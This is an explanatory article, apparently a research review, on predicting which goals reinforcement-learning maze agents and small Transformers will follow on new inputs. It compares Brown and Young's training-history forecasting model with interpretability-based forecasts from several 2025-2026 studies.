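The fitted starting values are −1.11 for red, −0.27 for crosses and −0.65 for diamonds. A red cross therefore starts at −1.38 and has to rise by 2.82 to reach 1.43. The formula uses the table to divide that rise between red and cross. Red's share is (4.516 − 0.414)/12.570, or 33%, where 12.570 is the sum of the four table entries for red and cross. Cross gets the other 67%. Red therefore rises by 0.92 to −0.19, and cross by 1.90 to 1.63.

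Repeating the calculation for each stage gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

Every object has one colour and one shape, so the model's predictions depend only on the sum of their values. Adding 1 to every colour's value and subtracting 1 from every shape's would leave the predictions unchanged, so comparing a colour's value directly with a shape's isn't meaningful.

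When the two-stage agents choose between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the colour cancels out, so only the difference between the shapes matters. Among the mazes where the agent reaches either object, the model predicts that the agent trained on the cross second will choose the cross 39% of the time, and that the agent trained on the cross first will choose it 73% of the time. Brown and Young observed an effect in the same direction in the real agents.

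### How accurate the forecasts were

To score a forecast, Brown and Young compared the predicted probabilities $q$ of the three outcomes with the observed frequencies $\hat p$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k \hat p_k \log\frac{\hat p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero for a perfect forecast. They compared their model with simpler and more elaborate versions, and tested each on kinds of training that had played no part in the fitting:

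| Forecast | Fitted to all agents | Held-out agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Separate values for pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No influence between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
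| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model did almost as well on held-out agents as on those it was fitted to, so it had not just memorised the results. Two-stage agents were a harder test, because the fitting data contained no example of one goal following another. Even so, the model's error was about half that of assigning equal probabilities. Much of this improvement comes from the simulated learning, which can run a second stage without needing an example of one.

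Forecasts based only on the last goal were much worse, which confirms that earlier training matters. Accounting for the order of the stages improved the forecasts surprisingly little. A version that ignored order came within 0.002 of the full model on the complete data, although the gap was wider for two-stage agents when the models were fitted only to one-stage agents. Brown and Young acknowledge that order effects account for a small part of the variation and that their model may not capture them fully.

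Fitting 24 object scores to each agent's own choices gives an error of 0.092, the lowest possible for any forecast that assumes Boltzmann rationality. If each object's score must be the sum of one value for its colour and one for its shape, the lowest possible error is 0.125. Part of the model's remaining error therefore comes from treating colour and shape as separate, and another part comes from predicting their values wrongly.

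On the complete data, the model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for 87.7% of pairs. That figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only the trials in which the agent reached one of the two objects. The second calculation probably includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, so a few trials can determine which one it reached more often. The model's probabilities were less accurate. On average, it assigned about 20 percentage points of probability to the wrong outcome.

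### Green objects and new shapes

Of the 276 test pairs, 66 contain only colours and shapes that goals had in training. The other 210 include something green, a circle or a hollow diamond, so the overall accuracy depends heavily on these features. Brown and Young don't report a separate score for them.

These features were new to the agents as goals, but green, circle and hollow diamond each have their own row in $S$, which Brown and Young fitted to the way agents in the experiment responded to them. The model can combine those rows with a new agent's training history, but it has no rows for a purple star, which no agent has faced.

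The fitted similarities offer some hints for estimating a missing row. Training on a diamond raised the value of circles much more than that of hollow diamonds (the entries are 1.28 and about zero), while training on a ring raised the value of hollow diamonds (0.73). Whether a shape was solid or hollow apparently affected these networks' values more than its outline did, so expecting "diamond" to carry over to "hollow diamond" would have been wrong. Similarity measured from the pixels, or from the activations of an untrained network, might predict the rows better, but Brown and Young did not test this.

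### Training history or the finished network?

A forecast based only on the training description is the same for every agent with that description. Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, so we can't tell from their data how much of the remaining error comes from random seeds. They argue that having many similar sequences partly makes up for this. Similar sequences do let the forecasting model learn average effects, but two agents trained on the same sequence could still prefer different objects, as happened in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments.

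Researchers can learn a random seed's effects only from the trained agent, by studying its behaviour or its network's internals. For example, a preference between red and green lines helped to predict another choice. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts based on internals with forecasts based on training settings, though not in reinforcement learning.

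Researchers trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, just as the CoinRun agent could succeed by going for the coin or going right. Strings such as "))((" distinguish the two rules because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

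All the networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but they differed from one another on the new strings. Some accepted them, as a counting rule would, and others mostly rejected them. Eighteen networks classified the new strings by the first bracket alone. They could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it would have produced many mistakes. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data could shift accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

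Li and colleagues then looked at attention, which determines how much each earlier symbol contributes to the network's answer. Using only familiar strings, they searched for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far from positions where they hadn't. Among 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because few of the two-layer networks learned to count.

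A fairer measure is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Li and colleagues calculated it for networks that had played no part in fitting the forecasts:

| Forecast from | Similar settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
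| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings, such as weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), gave the best forecast when the data included networks trained in the same way. They were almost useless for unfamiliar settings, while the networks' internals kept much of their predictive value.

Training history may still be useful for new kinds of training. The forecast from settings was a simple regression that didn't model how learning works. Brown and Young's model simulates learning, and it did carry over from one stage to two.

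A second experiment by Li and colleagues is more relevant to the problem of seeds. They studied 79 language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions. The models had identical settings and differed essentially only in their seeds, so their settings could not be used to predict how their behavior would differ. The training sentences fitted two grammatical rules, and a particular attention pattern on familiar sentences predicted which rule a model would follow with a score of 0.76, well above guessing but far from reliable.

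Surprisingly, attention heads that predict a network's behaviour need not cause it. Li and colleagues replaced the attention in the bracket networks with equal attention to all earlier symbols. Doing this to one type of head made the networks follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but doing it to the more common type made them follow the rule more, so those heads had been reducing the behaviour they predicted. In the language models, disabling the predictive heads made almost no difference.

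In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about which internal features to use. They predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct on unfamiliar inputs, and found that features with a causal role in the answers gave better predictions than features without one. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network had learned, rather than whether its answers would be right. A side effect of learning a rule can distinguish one network from another even if it plays no part in any particular answer.

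An internal feature's meaning can also be ambiguous on familiar data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that fires for all of them could represent "doctor" or "male", and no training example would show which. A channel that responds to yellow lines is ambiguous in the same way. They argue that an interpretation should therefore make predictions that new inputs could prove wrong.

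*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe trained to predict a language model's preferences among tasks from the model's activations. For each of 14 topics, the researchers trained the probe on the other 13 and tested it on the one left out. It predicted the preferences better than a similar probe that used a separate model's description of the text, and its advantage was larger on left-out topics than on familiar ones. The model's own activations therefore contained information about its preferences that a good description of the task did not. But the probe needs the model's activations on a new task, so someone has to run the model on that task before predicting its preference.

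One could try to predict how game-playing agents will choose in the yellow-line mazes from their internal activations, without showing them any new object. One would blank out the red or green grid in ordinary training mazes and record how much the later activations change, which should show which grid each agent relies on. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek are right, that measurement would predict which agents choose a red line and which choose a green one, even among agents whose training differed only in the seed.
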